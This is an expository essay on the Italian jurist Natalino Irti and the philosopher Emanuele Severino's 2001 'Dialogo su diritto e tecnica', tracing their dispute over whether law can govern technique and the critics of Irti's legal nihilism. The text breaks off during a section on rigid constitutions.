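# Emanuele Severino and Natalino Irti's Dialogo su diritto e tecnica (2001)

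## The two authors and how the book came about, 2000–2001

*Dialogo su diritto e tecnica* (2001), by the jurist Natalino Irti and the philosopher Emanuele Severino, is a short Italian book about law and *tecnica*, a word that covers technology, technical skill and the whole organised use of science. "Technique" is the closest English word, though an imperfect one. They dispute whether law can regulate technique, or whether technique has become the rule of the modern world and law one of its instruments. Irti defends the independence of law, which Severino considers an illusion.

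Severino and Irti both hold that modern thought has done away with any law higher than those human beings make, but they disagree about what follows from its loss.

### Positive law, natural law and legal dualism

Suppose a parliament follows the correct procedure and passes a statute that lets the state take farmland without paying the owners. The statute is positive law, meaning law that people make at a particular time and place and can repeal. A farmer who loses her fields may answer that it is not true law, because God, nature or reason gives people a right to what they own. She is appealing to natural law, a higher law by which we could judge positive law. Legal dualism is the view that there is always a higher law of this kind, so even a valid statute can be judged against it.

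Without a higher law, the farmer can still object, but only by means that are as man-made as the statute. She can campaign for the statute's repeal or cite an article of the constitution that guarantees compensation, though an assembly wrote that article too, and a later assembly may amend it.

Irti starts from positive law. In the "Autobiografia giuridica" that Gatt and Montinaro (2023) published with their study of his work, he treats the appeal to values above the law as a profession of faith, which nobody can refute. In his view, a judge who decided by such a faith would no longer be applying a rule to the case, and even the demand for justice is a demand that some other rule become positive law. He wrote this in the last years of his life, but he says that his insistence on positive law is perhaps the one thing that unites all his work.

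### Irti before the dialogue

Irti was a scholar of civil law, the law of property, contracts and other dealings between private persons. He studied in Rome under Emilio Betti, a severe and famous scholar of Roman law who wrote a general theory of interpretation. From then on he held that legal science studies positive norms, and that legal scholars sometimes need philosophy to answer their own questions. Adnkronos' *Addio a Natalino Irti, maestro del diritto civile italiano* (2026) reported that he died in June of that year, aged 90.

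He put forward the first in a talk at Salamanca in 1978, which became the essay "L'età della decodificazione" ("The age of decodification"). Lawyers had seen the civil code as the centre of private law, and special statutes as passing exceptions to it. Irti argued that these statutes were no longer exceptions, because they contained principles of their own. A statute on farm tenancies might protect the tenant on a principle that appears nowhere in the code's general law of contract. A lawyer with a tenancy case then reasons from the statute and relies less on the code. As such statutes multiply, private law breaks up into what Irti called micro-systems, each with its own logic and often its own technical vocabulary. More than forty years later, in the autobiography, he found in those pages a "vein" of nihilism, meaning the loss of a centre and of any sense of where the law was heading. He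 also found the theme of technique there, in the new technical languages, but he admits that he had barely glimpsed either theme at the time.

The second and more important thesis concerns the market. In *L'ordine giuridico del mercato* ("The legal order of the market"), first published in 1998, Irti attacked the belief that a market economy is a natural order with immutable laws, which legislators ought to copy or leave alone. He considered this belief a new form of natural law, since its defenders again use "nature" as the standard for judging enacted law. He argued that the market is instead a *locus artificialis*, an artificial place, which political decisions shape through law.

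Irti gives his reasons in *Diritto del mercato*, a later summary of the book. Every exchange presupposes that one thing is mine and another yours. Property rules have to supply that distinction, because trade begins from it and so cannot create it. Agreements also need a remedy when somebody breaks them, and the injured party seeks it from the courts and the coercive force of a state. The supposed laws of the economy are therefore full of legal institutions, from private property to the duty to perform a contract, that resulted from past political battles. Whoever decides on these institutions decides whether the economy will be market, collectivist or mixed.

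Irti's most demanding opponent was the economist Friedrich August von Hayek. Hayek distinguished an order that people construct with laws they have willed (*taxis*) from an order that rests on rules they have "found" (*cosmos*), and he preferred the second. In the 2003 edition of *L'ordine giuridico del mercato*, Irti devotes a section to these distinctions and then criticizes them. He replies that preferring found rules to made ones is itself a decision, which Hayek was urging people to take, and that such rules could only be found in the history of institutions produced by human will. The first point seems sound. The second is less secure, since a custom may grow up over centuries without anyone willing it as a parliament wills a statute.

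Irti's thesis about the market already contains the outline of his answer to Severino about technique. He looks for the decisions that made a process possible and that could go the other way, while others see a process with its own laws, to which jurists can only adapt. The thesis also gave him an answer to the complaint that business now spans the planet while law stops at the border. He argued that modern law is artificial, tied neither to nature nor to any particular soil, so states can extend it by treaty until it covers the same ground as the thing they want to regulate. Irti describes this artificiality as "fraternal" to the planetary union of economy and technique, and concludes that law can either oppose that union as an enemy or help it. The summary cites works from 2003, so this wording is later than the dialogue and may owe something to it. The argument shows only that law can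 oppose technique, since law's artificial character does not make legislators want to do so.

### Severino's three ideas

Severino (1929–2020) left a large and difficult body of work, but readers need only three ideas from it to follow his dispute with Irti. He set them out in a lecture in Moscow on 11 December 1998, fourteen months before he met Irti. The English text appeared as Severino (2011), in *Technics, Nihilism, Truth*.

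The first idea is becoming, the passage of things from nothing into being and back to nothing, as when a house is built and later destroyed. Severino says that Western thought since the Greeks has taken becoming to be the most evident fact. But the Greeks also wanted knowledge that no event could overturn. They called it *episteme*, a word he derives from a verb for standing over something and imposing oneself on it. With this knowledge came the eternal things of the Western tradition, including God.

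Severino argues that becoming and the eternal cannot both be real. An eternal law would bind everything, including things that do not exist yet. It would settle in advance what new things can be, which would give them a kind of existence beforehand, so they would not truly come from nothing. Anyone who accepts becoming must therefore reject every eternal law, including natural law as a standard valid for all times. On his account, the philosophy of the last century and a half drew this conclusion, and Nietzsche's phrase about the death of God is its best-known expression. The claim that a law gives future things a prior existence can be doubted, since a rule against killing applies to people not yet born without making them exist in any sense. Severino would probably reply that such a rule still rules out something wholly new, such as a new morality, which is a fair point about a law that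 claims to be eternal.

The second idea is nihilism, by which Severino means the belief that things come from nothing and return to it, rather than the usual sense that nothing has value or purpose. By this definition, nearly everybody in the West is a nihilist, including Christians who believe that God created the world out of nothing. In *The Essence of Nihilism*, Severino (1972) retold the history of Western philosophy as the development of this belief, which he called "the greatest folly" because he thought it was false.

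In the Moscow lecture, Severino argues from the example of burning wood. When people say that wood becomes ash, he says, they mean not only that there was wood and now there is ash, but that the wood has become the ash. It follows that the wood is ash, and so that a thing is something other than itself, which is a contradiction and therefore cannot exist. Severino considers the reply that at the end only the ash is there and the wood has gone. He answers that this leaves out what people meant, that it was *the wood* that turned into ash. Many readers will still want to say that the same matter was wood at noon and ash at one o'clock, without contradiction. Severino accepted that his view makes every being eternal. In 1970 the Vatican's office for doctrine ruled that his ideas were incompatible with Christianity.

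Severino's account of technique concerns what must happen among people who believe in becoming, whether or not the belief is true, so his dispute with Irti does not depend on who is right about the ash. Irti writes as someone who shares that belief, and in his later books he describes legal norms themselves as coming from nothing and returning to nothing.

The third idea is technique, by which Severino means the organised, science-guided capacity to achieve ends and to increase that capacity without limit. A dam or a vaccine factory is part of it, but he does not mean any single machine. The translator of the lecture writes "technics" to distinguish the concept from "technology". Colaiori (2022), in *Razionalità della tecnica e irrazionalità della produzione giuridica nel mercato capitalistico dell'informazione*, quotes a later definition by Severino, in which technique is "the supreme form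 of action", able to transform the organic and inorganic world for boundless purposes.

Severino distinguishes technique from capitalism and Christianity by the kind of end it has. Capitalists want profit and Christians want a Christian world, and pursuing either end excludes the other. Technique, in his account, excludes no particular end, because its own end is to increase the power to achieve ends in general. In Verso's *There will be no third world war*, he contrasts this purpose with human well-being in any of its versions, Christian, capitalist, communist or democratic. Speaking of technique's purpose makes it sound like a person, so the claim is easier to assess in terms of what people do. People who fight for their ends with technical means have reason to expand those means, whatever the ends are. From this, Severino argues that a force that relies on technique as its means ends up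 serving the growth of that means.

The third idea depends on the first. Belief in eternal truths gave people grounds for telling engineers and rulers that certain things must never happen. Severino argues that once people believe only in becoming, they lose those grounds, and no limit on technique is binding.

Irti came to use the same word, "technique", with a different emphasis. In the autobiography that Gatt and Montinaro published, he describes technique as will to power, together with the apparatus that the will uses to reach its ends. In this description, somebody's will comes first and the apparatus serves it. Severino denies this when he says it is an illusion to believe that technique is a mere tool. Part of their disagreement therefore lies in what each man means by the word.

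### From Catania to Laterza

Irti dated the beginning of the exchange to 1979. Severino published an article in the newspaper *Corriere della Sera* on 28 November of that year, and Irti used it as the starting point for a short essay, "Le ragioni delle leggi e la legge della ragione" ("The reasons of laws and the law of reason"). He argued that each jurist chooses the principle from which a legal system follows, and that nobody can choose two systems at once, because each demands complete adherence, though anyone may leave one for another. As far as Irti could remember, Severino had no occasion to reply, and the two did not meet for another twenty years.

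Severino and Irti met in Catania on 8 February 2000, at a conference of jurists and philosophers that Pietro Barcellona had promoted. Their papers appeared the same year in *Contratto e impresa*, a law journal directed by Francesco Galgano, under the title "Le domande del giurista e le risposte del filosofo" ("The jurist's questions and the philosopher's answers"), which fairly describes the first round of their exchange. Some later works give the wrong year. Colaiori, for instance, cites the text as from 2002, but her page references, 671 and 674, fit the article in the 2000 volume, which starts on page 665.

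Other scholars soon joined the debate, including the philosopher of law Bruno Romano and the eminent civil lawyer Luigi Mengoni. In "Diritto e tecnica", printed at the front of the 2001 volume of the *Rivista trimestrale di diritto e procedura civile*, Mengoni argued against both Severino and Irti that there are objective values that do not depend on positive law.

Laterza published the 111-page book in September 2001. Irti and Severino reprinted the Catania texts as a first "act" and added a second, previously unpublished, in which they reply to each other. Irti then answers Mengoni and Romano in a postscript, to which Severino does not contribute.

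Irti and Severino continued their discussion after the book. Irti dedicated *L'uso giuridico della natura* (2013) to Severino, with a Latin phrase about harmony in discord, and Severino returned to his own theses in *Il tramonto della politica* (2017). Neither seems to have changed the other's mind much. In a *Corriere della Sera* article that Fondazione Bassetti excerpted, Irti restated his view that law, and the politics behind it, is a power different from technique and able to confront it. He came to think that the exchange had mattered more than either thesis, because it showed that jurists now faced questions they could not settle by reading statutes closely.

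## The dispute in the book: whether law can govern technique

Irti put the questions in Catania, and Severino answered them. Lawyers usually assume that law regulates technique, as when a statute specifies who may open a laboratory and what they may do there. Irti and Severino ask whether law still does this.

### Irti's thesis: somebody still has to choose the ends

Irti gives up any claim to truth at the start. Punzi (2010), in *Esiste una via d'uscita dal nichilismo?*, describes Irti's view that law comes from decisions and never from ultimate reasons that could count as true. On this view, a parliament that bans a drug is deciding to forbid it rather than discovering that it is forbidden.

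For Irti, the choice of ends remains. Colaiori, citing Irti's Catania paper among other texts, reports Irti's view that norms which no longer aim at truth, an ethic or a value should at least serve ideological purposes. If they do not, efficiency and usefulness decide everything, and the choice between just and unjust stops mattering.

Irti does not use "ideology" as an insult. His *La tenaglia* ("The pincers", 2008) defends political ideology and distinguishes the ideologue from the doctrinaire. The ideologue starts from a conception of life and applies it to reality from the inside, while the doctrinaire judges reality from outside and calls the facts mistaken when they do not fit. Punzi adds that ideologues of Irti's kind must keep testing their ideas, because they work on something that can resist them.

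Irti concludes that law is a power distinct from technique and able to confront it, because technical knowledge cannot determine which ends to pursue. Engineers, for example, can tell a parliament what a nuclear power station would cost and how likely an accident is, but they cannot, as engineers, tell it whether cheap electricity is worth that risk, because the answer depends on what people want. Somebody has to decide, and in a modern state the decision takes the form of law, enforced by courts and police.

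The word "should" in Colaiori's summary points to a weakness in Irti's position. Claiming that every norm expresses a choice of ends is different from claiming that legislators ought to make such choices. If legislators stop choosing and simply pass whatever experts and markets require, Irti may still be right that they ought to choose, but law will no longer be an independent power. Severino argues that legislators cannot avoid this outcome.

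### Severino's answer: the reversal of means and end

Severino also starts from the loss of truth, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. His argument has six steps.

1. Every great force relies on technique. Governments, businesses, churches and courts all use science-guided means to reach their ends.
2. These forces compete. Their ends exclude one another, so the people who pursue each end need means at least as strong as their rivals' means.
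3. Restraint costs power. People who hold back their means for the sake of their end grow weaker than rivals who do not, and so become less able to reach that end.
4. Increasing the means therefore becomes the end. Whenever the original end conflicts with the growth of the means, those who want to survive choose growth. They keep the original end only as far as it helps.
5. No absolute truth forbids this. Philosophers since the nineteenth century have removed the eternal laws that could have done so.
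6. Law receives its content from technique. Parliaments still vote, but they vote for what the growth of technique requires.

Colaiori's summary of the Catania paper supports the outline. She reports that Severino ascribes to technique an "effective power" to dominate the other forces. On the sixth step, she compares today's legislator to a medieval prince, who announced rules he had not made. In *Democrazia, tecnica, capitalismo*, Severino (2009) applies the reversal twice, so that democracy becomes a means of capitalism and capitalism becomes a means of technique. The fifth step comes from the account of becoming he had already given in Moscow.

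In the fourth step, Severino claims that an activity changes its nature when its purpose changes, not only that people spend too much on their tools. A company that funds research in order to make a profit is capitalist. If its owners come to accept profit only because it pays for more research, the company may look the same from outside, but it is no longer capitalist in the old sense. In the same way, a parliament could go on passing laws with the same ceremony after the purpose of law had become to serve technique.

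### Two states and a new kind of grain

An invented case shows where Severino and Irti disagree. Scientists develop a grain that doubles the harvest but kills most wild insects wherever it grows. State A bans it by law because its citizens want to protect the wildlife in their countryside. State B allows it.

Severino would expect State A to regret the ban. State B's grain is cheaper, its exports grow, and its government can spend the extra revenue on roads, laboratories and weapons. After some years State A is poorer and weaker than its neighbour, and may be unable to protect its countryside or anything else. Its parliament then repeals the ban. The members may give speeches about freedom for farmers, but on Severino's account they repeal it because the grain makes the states that grow it more powerful.

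Irti would point out that the story contains many decisions. State A's parliament chose the insects and State B's chose the harvest, and State A's members could refuse to repeal their law. Even the competition between the two countries' farmers depends on law. State B's cheap grain ruins farmers in State A only if State A lets it in, and a parliament that can ban a crop can also tax or ban an import. This is Irti's old argument that the market looks like a natural force but is partly the work of earlier legislators. He would add that the two states can sign a treaty.

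The import ban is a good answer to the economic half of Severino's story, since State A can close its market to grain by statute. But a statute cannot keep out an army, so the ban is a poor answer to the military half, and the treaty is the more important suggestion.

### Does competition make the outcome necessary?

Severino claims that the reversal must happen, but his second and third steps show only that restraint harms a state when its rivals are free to go ahead, the technique gives them a large advantage, and the state can do nothing about it. If any of these conditions fails, the pressure on the state weakens.

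An agreement among rivals targets the first condition. If State A and State B both give up the grain, neither falls behind the other. Each would gain by cheating while the other kept its word, but the agreement can still hold if each side can detect a breach and respond before the cheater gains a decisive lead, and if both expect to need each other's cooperation for years.

Law has had mixed success in controlling weapons. The states that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023, under international inspection. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors, and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. Severino could fairly say that chemical weapons were never decisive between great powers, so states lost little by giving them up. A decisive technique with no substitute would be a harder test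 of law's power, and rivals have seldom renounced one.

Severino could also reply that inspectors need satellites, sensors and laboratories, so even a successful ban adds to the total power of technique. This seems right, but it does not rescue his sixth step. If two governments use satellites to enforce a ban on a grain, the content of the law still comes from what the governments wanted. The reply also shifts the claim from particular inventions, which are what matter to a legislator and to the insects, to human power as a whole, where no single ban could count against it.

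Competition alone also does not turn a means into an end. An army that cannot eat will lose, but feeding soldiers does not become the purpose of the war. Severino needs growth to win *every* serious conflict with the original end, and he relies on his fifth step to show that it does. Since no limit is absolute, people may cross any limit, and in a long enough history somebody will try. This is a plausible forecast, but it does not strictly follow, because people can keep a rule for a very long time without believing that it is eternal.

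*Per introdurre alla lettura*, the introduction to a collection of essays on Italian jurists, also rejects necessity, though on other grounds. It treats the dominance of technique as one possibility, which Western culture brought about, rather than as the West's destiny. It gives historical causes, including secularisation and the habit of basing power over other people on control of innovation. If this account is correct, the West could have developed differently and may still do so.

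### The replies: one technique or many

In the second half of the book, Irti and Severino reply to each other. Irti was still defending his side in 2015 and 2016, when he gave a lecture in Bologna and Naples that looked back on his exchanges with Severino and Mengoni. In the printed version, *Diritto e tecnica* (Irti, 2016), he denies that there is a single technique whose only purpose is to increase the power to achieve purposes. He sees many techniques, including law, with different purposes that sometimes converge.

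Severino's case depends on "technique" being one thing with one direction. Irti sees a chemical company, a health ministry and an air force, each with a definite aim and willing to obstruct the others. On this view, people want specific things, such as to sell a pesticide or win an election, and nobody wants the power to achieve ends in general.

Severino could reply, using his definition, that the company, the ministry and the air force want different things, but all three want more capacity to get them and draw on the same science. This common interest is what he means by the purpose of technique. But it does not give them a single will, just as two armies at war remain separate although both want more ammunition. Severino's stronger point is that both armies will support the growth of ammunition factories whatever else they disagree about. This again establishes only a tendency and leaves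 the outcome open.

Irti's answer required a concession, and in the 2016 essay he no longer places law outside technique. A law, he writes, consists of commands from some people to others, and one will counts for more than another because it can compel obedience. Drafting a statute is a technical job, since the drafter should ask of people neither more nor less than the purpose requires. Courts and police are technical means too. But law remains sovereign in the choice of ends. In *L'uso giuridico della natura*, the book he dedicated to Severino, Irti had already described law and technique as two forms of the will to power, with no ranking between them.

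*Per introdurre alla lettura* concludes from this that Irti radicalised Severino by showing that law today is nothing but technique. This is half right, because Irti accepted that law works technically but held that its purposes come only from human will. Still, if law is one power among several, its ability to restrain the others depends on its strength at the time. Irti's mature thesis is that law can win, but he gives no assurance that it will.

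He had made the same point in an article on the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and later his armaments minister, published in *Corriere della Sera* on a 17 February, probably in the mid-2000s. The passages excerpted by Fondazione Bassetti begin with the Nuremberg trial of Admiral Karl Dönitz. Dönitz produced a statement by the American admiral Chester Nimitz that the United States had also waged unrestricted submarine warfare, in the Pacific. Speer commented that aircraft and better methods of detection had annulled the legal rule. He called this the first example of technique's power to set new legal standards, which might lead to the legalised killing of countless people.

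Irti thought Speer's remark anticipated Heidegger and Severino, for whom technique is more than a tool. If Speer was right, "lawful" just means "conforming to technique". Irti objected that this view gives technique the attributes of an ancient god. He preferred to see history as a conflict between several wills to power whose result nobody can foresee. He ended with a choice: either technical progress determines what is legal, or law has its own criterion and can prescribe how far a technique may develop and how people may use it.

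The Nuremberg judgment does not fit either alternative neatly. The judges found that Dönitz had broken the rules of submarine warfare, so the rules still existed. But they did not base his sentence on these breaches, citing Nimitz's answers and a British order to sink ships on sight. Severino could see his third step in this, since neither side had held back its submarines. Yet nothing about the submarines required the judges to give the enemy's conduct that weight, so their decision also gives Irti some support.

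Irti and Severino therefore agree that law has no foundation in truth and that no higher law can stop technique. But Irti holds that choosing an end is a power in its own right, whereas Severino thinks the choice loses its independence as soon as people need strong means to carry it out. Severino takes "technique" to mean one will that uses all the others, while Irti takes it to mean many wills, including those of lawmakers. Severino also considers the outcome necessary, while Irti considers it open.

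### Mengoni, Romano and the postscript

Luigi Mengoni rejected the premise. According to Colaiori, he said in his 2001 article that politics, and the law that expresses it, had been able to reduce the power of technique. This resembles Irti's view, but Mengoni, unlike Irti, held it because he thought that some values are objective and that people can reason about ends.

Nogler (2006), in *L'itinerario metodologico di Luigi Mengoni*, places Mengoni in a movement that began in Germany to revive practical philosophy, the study of how people choose and act. Its members opposed Max Weber's ideal of value-free reasoning, which they blamed for reducing politics and law to techniques for supplying means, whatever their purpose. Mengoni argued that a judge always reads a statute with some prior understanding of what it is for, and should examine that understanding critically. He thought legal positivists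 had hidden the moral core of law behind a system of formal concepts.

One of Nogler's examples is the good-faith clause of the German civil code. From the 1920s, German courts used this clause to bring principles of solidarity into contract law, although its drafters had not meant to let judges fill gaps in the statute. For Mengoni's side, this shows judges changing the law by arguing about values. But courts under the Nazis used similar general clauses to bring the regime's ideology into private law. Mengoni could answer that those judges reasoned badly, but he would then need a way to tell good moral reasoning from bad that does not depend on who controls the courts.

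Mengoni's position has a clear advantage over Severino's. If there are good reasons to protect the countryside, State A's citizens have grounds to keep protecting it when that becomes expensive, and an argument to offer the citizens of State B. But good reasons do not make State A any stronger. They would affect the competition only if enough people on both sides found them convincing.

Bruno Romano's objection concerns the person who is supposed to choose. Punzi cites a book that Romano published in the same year as the dialogue for its criticism of Irti's reliance on procedures, which can give legal form to any content. In a later book Romano described a social system in which decisions belong to nobody and things function "without authors, purposes or sense". According to Argiroffi's *Una Filosofia del diritto secondo Bruno Romano*, Romano thought that people in such a system are no longer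 subjects with unconditional rights and become bundles of fragments, each useful to a different system. For example, a shop treats a man as a consumer, an insurer treats him as a set of data, and nobody has to treat him as a whole person.

Romano's point is a problem for Irti, who answers Severino by insisting that somebody decides. If a decision needs no reasons, it is hard to distinguish from an event in which the stronger side prevailed, and Severino could describe that event without mentioning choice. Irti can reply that a vote differs from a natural event such as a landslide even when the voters give no reasons, because they could have voted otherwise. This reply preserves choice but not the responsibility that Romano wanted to preserve with it.

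Irti answered both critics in the postscript, and he held to his position against Mengoni in the 2016 essay, which has a section titled "The claim to 'truth'". He maintains that there are no values above history and positive law to guide people among the many ends open to them, so they have to decide by their own will alone. The same principle applies to Romano's unconditional rights, since Punzi notes that Irti rejects every law prior to or above positive law, including human rights.

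The answer is consistent, but it weakens Irti's position against Severino. In the 2016 essay, Irti quotes with admiration Nietzsche's prediction that people will feel no duty to a law except to bow for the moment to the power behind it, and will then work to undermine it with a new majority. On those terms, State A's ban on the grain lasts as long as the majority that passed it, and State B can wait for an election to replace that majority.

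## Irti's legal nihilism and its critics, 2002–2013

Irti spent the next decade working out what law becomes when norms rest on human will alone and there is no outside standard to judge them by. He called this condition legal nihilism and first described it in a 2002 article, "Nichilismo e metodo giuridico" ("Nihilism and legal method"), which he reprinted with other essays in *Nichilismo giuridico* (2004). *Il salvagente della forma* ("The lifebelt of form") followed in 2007 and *Diritto senza verità* ("Law without truth") in 2011. Portaluri, in a review of *L'uso giuridico della natura* ("The legal use of nature", 2013), treats the three earlier books as a trilogy.

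Vogliotti (2019), in *Fragilità della Costituzione e nichilismo giuridico*, reports that Irti's theory won no converts and that most Italian jurists opposed it. He opposes it too, but he takes it seriously, partly because Irti had been right about the decline of the civil code.

### How law lost its foundations

Irti tells the history of law as a series of losses. People first placed the higher law in the will of a god, and later in nature, which they thought eternal, unlike human history. Philosophers and scientists then came to see nature as a set of human perspectives, so people could no longer derive law from it. Reason remained, and in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries jurists held that people could use it to discover rules valid for everyone. But only an authority could turn those rules into law that courts would enforce. Once lawyers based the validity of law on that authority's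 will, they no longer needed reason as its foundation.

Irti returned to the subject of nature in the 2013 book. As Portaluri explains, Irti argues that modern scientists first separated nature from theology, so that people studied nature to explain it and no longer to find messages from God. People then came to see that their picture of nature depends on their own viewpoint and instruments. Irti concludes that anyone who cites nature in a legal dispute is expressing a wish to change or keep the existing law. On this view, two politicians who cite nature for and against divorce are having an ordinary political argument.

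Jurists tried several substitutes for the old foundations, including the spirit of the people, the nation state and the unity of the code, but each was tied to its own period. The last was a method that German scholars had developed and Italian civil lawyers used widely until the end of the 1950s. Scholars sorted the contents of any statute under general concepts such as "right" or "declaration of will". Irti compares the method to a detergent. It could make an emergency rent decree look like part of a timeless system. The method stopped working as special statutes multiplied, because scholars cannot give norms a coherence that their contents lack.

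This is a history of what people believed, so it cannot show that there is no divine law. Such a law could exist even if lawyers have stopped appealing to God. Irti regards these appeals as professions of faith, but a belief that nobody can refute may still be true.

### From produced norms to empty forms

Irti writes that the modern age has applied its boldest and cruellest word, "produce", to law. Legislators make norms as manufacturers make goods, and they can return them to the nothing they came from. In the grain example, State A's parliament produces a ban and later produces its repeal through the same procedure. In his view, this activity has no final goal, and the people who run it ask only that it work.

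Irti derives his formalism from his nihilism. If no legal content is necessary, any content is possible. People still have to know which of the competing demands is the law, and they have no shared standard for deciding by content. They can, however, check whether a demand has gone through the agreed procedure, so they come to rely on procedures that can take in anything. Donzelli (2024), in *La responsabilità sociale del giurista, oltre il formalismo e il nichilismo*, traces the image of procedures as "empty vessels" to the 2001 dialogue. Irti later compared them to a mill that grinds wheat and weeds alike.

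Irti calls form a lifebelt because it gives people some order when they have lost everything else. A political struggle ends, at least for a time, in a text that everyone can read. But he admits that form is "at the disposal of the victor", who controls the law by controlling the procedures.

Irti thinks jurists have less to do in such a world. They can no longer write great treatises, which presuppose a unifying principle, and must return to exegesis, the close reading of single norms. With luck, they will find a few norms that belong together, the micro-systems he had described in the 1970s. Jurists may fight for their values as citizens, but once a norm has passed in the agreed forms, the jurist "bows his head and is silent". The alternative is to reject the forms, which Irti calls the heroic decision of rebels and exiles, who sometimes establish a new legal order.

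The legal historian Paolo Grossi answered Irti in 2003, a year after the first article. According to Donzelli, Grossi compared Irti to a scholar whose papers are blowing around his study and who looks for paperweights when he should close the window. Grossi wanted jurists to look beneath formal law to the values people share. Irti would say that nobody has found a way to stop the disorder at its source.

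### Technique, the economy and the supply of ends

Any group may use the empty forms for its own purposes, but some groups are much stronger than others. Irti thinks the strongest are those behind what he calls techno-economy, the worldwide union of technology and business. He sees their influence in the vocabulary of lawyers, who now talk of "technique, production, procedure, functionality". He also sees it in what lawyers still mean by a rational law, one with mutually consistent purposes and precise means.

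Some critics suggested that a deeper law could be found in "society" or "experience". Irti replied that contemporary society has no centre and consists of ruins and fragments, and that if anything in it forms a whole, it is the power of techno-economy. In his view, these critics would only be replacing the nihilism of norms with the "icy" nihilism of the market.

Here Irti comes close to Severino's claim that law receives its content from technique. But he is describing the present state of a contest, which could still be reversed. In *La tenaglia* (2008) he wanted politicians to take part in that contest, complained that they had no purpose beyond the day's business, and called legal nihilism "the dark face of political pragmatism". Punzi finds it striking that the champion of legal nihilism criticizes the nihilism of societies without ideologies.

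Although Irti is a legal nihilist who recognises no standard above human will, he can make this criticism without contradiction because his grounds are practical. He argues that a government which only counts votes from one issue to the next cannot ask for loyalty, so its laws do not last. This argument gives politicians a reason to have some ideology, but not to prefer any particular one.

### Two senses of nihilism

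Irti holds that norms come from nothing and return to it. Severino calls the belief that anything does so nihilism, and he thinks it is always false. From Severino's point of view, therefore, Irti's theory is itself an example of nihilism.

The two definitions also apply to different people. A Catholic jurist who believes in both creation and natural law is a nihilist in Severino's sense but not in Irti's.

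According to Portaluri, Irti acknowledged that many passages of the 2013 book owed something to his long dialogue with Severino. The debt is visible in his language of being and nothing and in the importance he gives to technique. He left aside both Severino's view that technique must win and Severino's metaphysics, which goes back to the Greek philosopher Parmenides. Severa (2021) identifies the 1964 essay "Ritornare a Parmenide" ("Returning to Parmenides") as the basis of Severino's thought and quotes Parmenides' line that being is and cannot not be.

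Irti's history shows that people stopped believing in a higher law, but not that no such law exists. He could have used Severino's argument that becoming rules out eternal laws to support the stronger claim, but he would then have had to answer the doubts about that argument.

In *Il salvagente della forma*, Irti argues that his critics must either accept that everything in law is historical and passing or appeal to something immutable, such as God, eternal nature or the stable being of things. Severino takes the last of these positions, since he holds that every being is eternal. But this would not help a judge distinguish just statutes from unjust ones, because both would be eternal.

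Severino does not seem to have published a reply to the 2004 book. Donzelli's long list of writings on legal nihilism includes only one text by Severino, from 2001.

### Does Irti recommend what he describes?

Many readers took Irti for a cynic. Alvazzi del Frate (2020), in *Nihilisme juridique et responsabilité*, thinks they misunderstood him. In his view, Irti observes as a spectator that contemporary law has lost its fixed points of reference, without saying that this is good, and his critics have confused what is with what ought to be. Febbrajo (2006), in *Nichilismo giuridico e sociologia del diritto*, lends this reading some support, because he finds that the main features Irti attributes to modern law largely match those that sociologists of law had identified independently.

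Alvazzi del Frate adds that the theory makes legislators more responsible, because if they are completely free, they cannot attribute their decisions to custom, tradition or nature. A minister who cuts pensions, for instance, must admit choosing to do so and cannot say that the laws of the economy required it. He also defends Irti's formalism. He argues that procedures protect individuals from the powerful, even if they can obstruct social change, as opponents of formalism complain. For example, a government is less dangerous if it must pass and publish a law before it can imprison anyone.

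The point about procedure is correct but limited, since the Italian racial laws of 1938 also followed the procedures of the time. The claim that Irti only describes is harder to accept, because he calls nihilism a "medicine" against false ideas of unity and tells jurists how they should work. Vogliotti also doubts that a jurist can be a mere spectator. Following Aristotle, he distinguishes the study of nature from practical knowledge, which concerns human action and its purposes. An astronomer's theory doesn't affect the planets, but if a law professor teaches future judges that the constitution is only another statute, and they believe it, the constitution will protect people less.

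Bruno Romano's objection also applies to Irti's use of the word "responsible", since Irti can say that legislators did wrong only by the standard of somebody's will. His jurist, who bows and keeps silent, seems to have no responsibility for the content of the law. Piero Calamandrei, a jurist who had helped write the Italian constitution, rejected that role at a congress in Florence in 1950. In a passage Donzelli quotes, he said that jurists refused to be like excellent mechanics who build electric chairs, and wanted to know what human ends their work would serve.

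### Catholic and natural-law replies

Some religious critics accepted much of Irti's diagnosis. In *Il «nichilismo giuridico»* (La Civiltà Cattolica, 2005), Ottavio De Bertolis, who taught canon law at the Gregorian University in Rome, agrees that law now depends on history and human beings. But he denies that the legislator's will can be its only basis. He argues that in Roman, medieval and canon law, rules come from the reality of things as people at a given time understand it, so the rules can change.

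Gentile (2008), in *Le tre stanze della filosofia del diritto*, goes further and criticizes the formalism of legal positivists in general, which he thinks exposes law to a creeping nihilism. He cites Irti only in his notes. Gentile starts with Plato's account of how a city arises. A farmer, a builder, a weaver and a shoemaker come together because none of them can meet all his needs alone. When they exchange their products, they already need a rule about what each owes the others. Gentile concludes that the rule is part of their relationship from the start and that no sovereign has to add it.

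Irti could answer, as he had answered believers in a natural market, that the exchange already depends on property rules. Gentile might reply that people recognised "mine" and "yours" long before there were parliaments. This reply is plausible for shoes but much less so for patents or company shares, because there is little to recognise until a legislator acts.

Gentile's second argument, which is harder to answer, is that power alone cannot explain why anyone *ought* to obey, since a bandit can also give orders and enforce them. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, on whom Irti relied, had presupposed a "basic norm" requiring people to obey the established power. Gentile objects that this norm works only because people already have a sense of duty, which the power did not create. Irti can distinguish a tax collector from a bandit because the tax collector follows the agreed forms, but his only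 explanation for why those forms bind people who never agreed to them is the force behind them. He accepts this consequence, and many of his critics think it is reason enough to reject the theory.

Favaro (2018), like De Bertolis, starts by admitting the nihilistic drift. He wants jurists to recover what is right in each concrete case and to trust in prudence, the practical judgement that comes with experience. This advice does not settle what should happen when two prudent jurists disagree and somebody's decision has to prevail. Punzi suggests that politics lost its purposes when it turned away from religious questions, and that Europeans should return to ideas such as the dignity of each individual, which no political authority may take away. Punzi believes these ideas are true, but Irti could welcome them as one more ideology competing for a majority.

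### Would a rigid constitution refute Irti?

Irti's secular critics argue that rigid constitutions, which parliament cannot change by ordinary statute, disprove his theory. Vogliotti argues that constitutionalism, the tradition of limiting power by law, is the opposite of a theory that reduces law to power. He thinks the European constitutions written after 1945 restored legal dualism in a new form, with the constitution taking the place of natural law.

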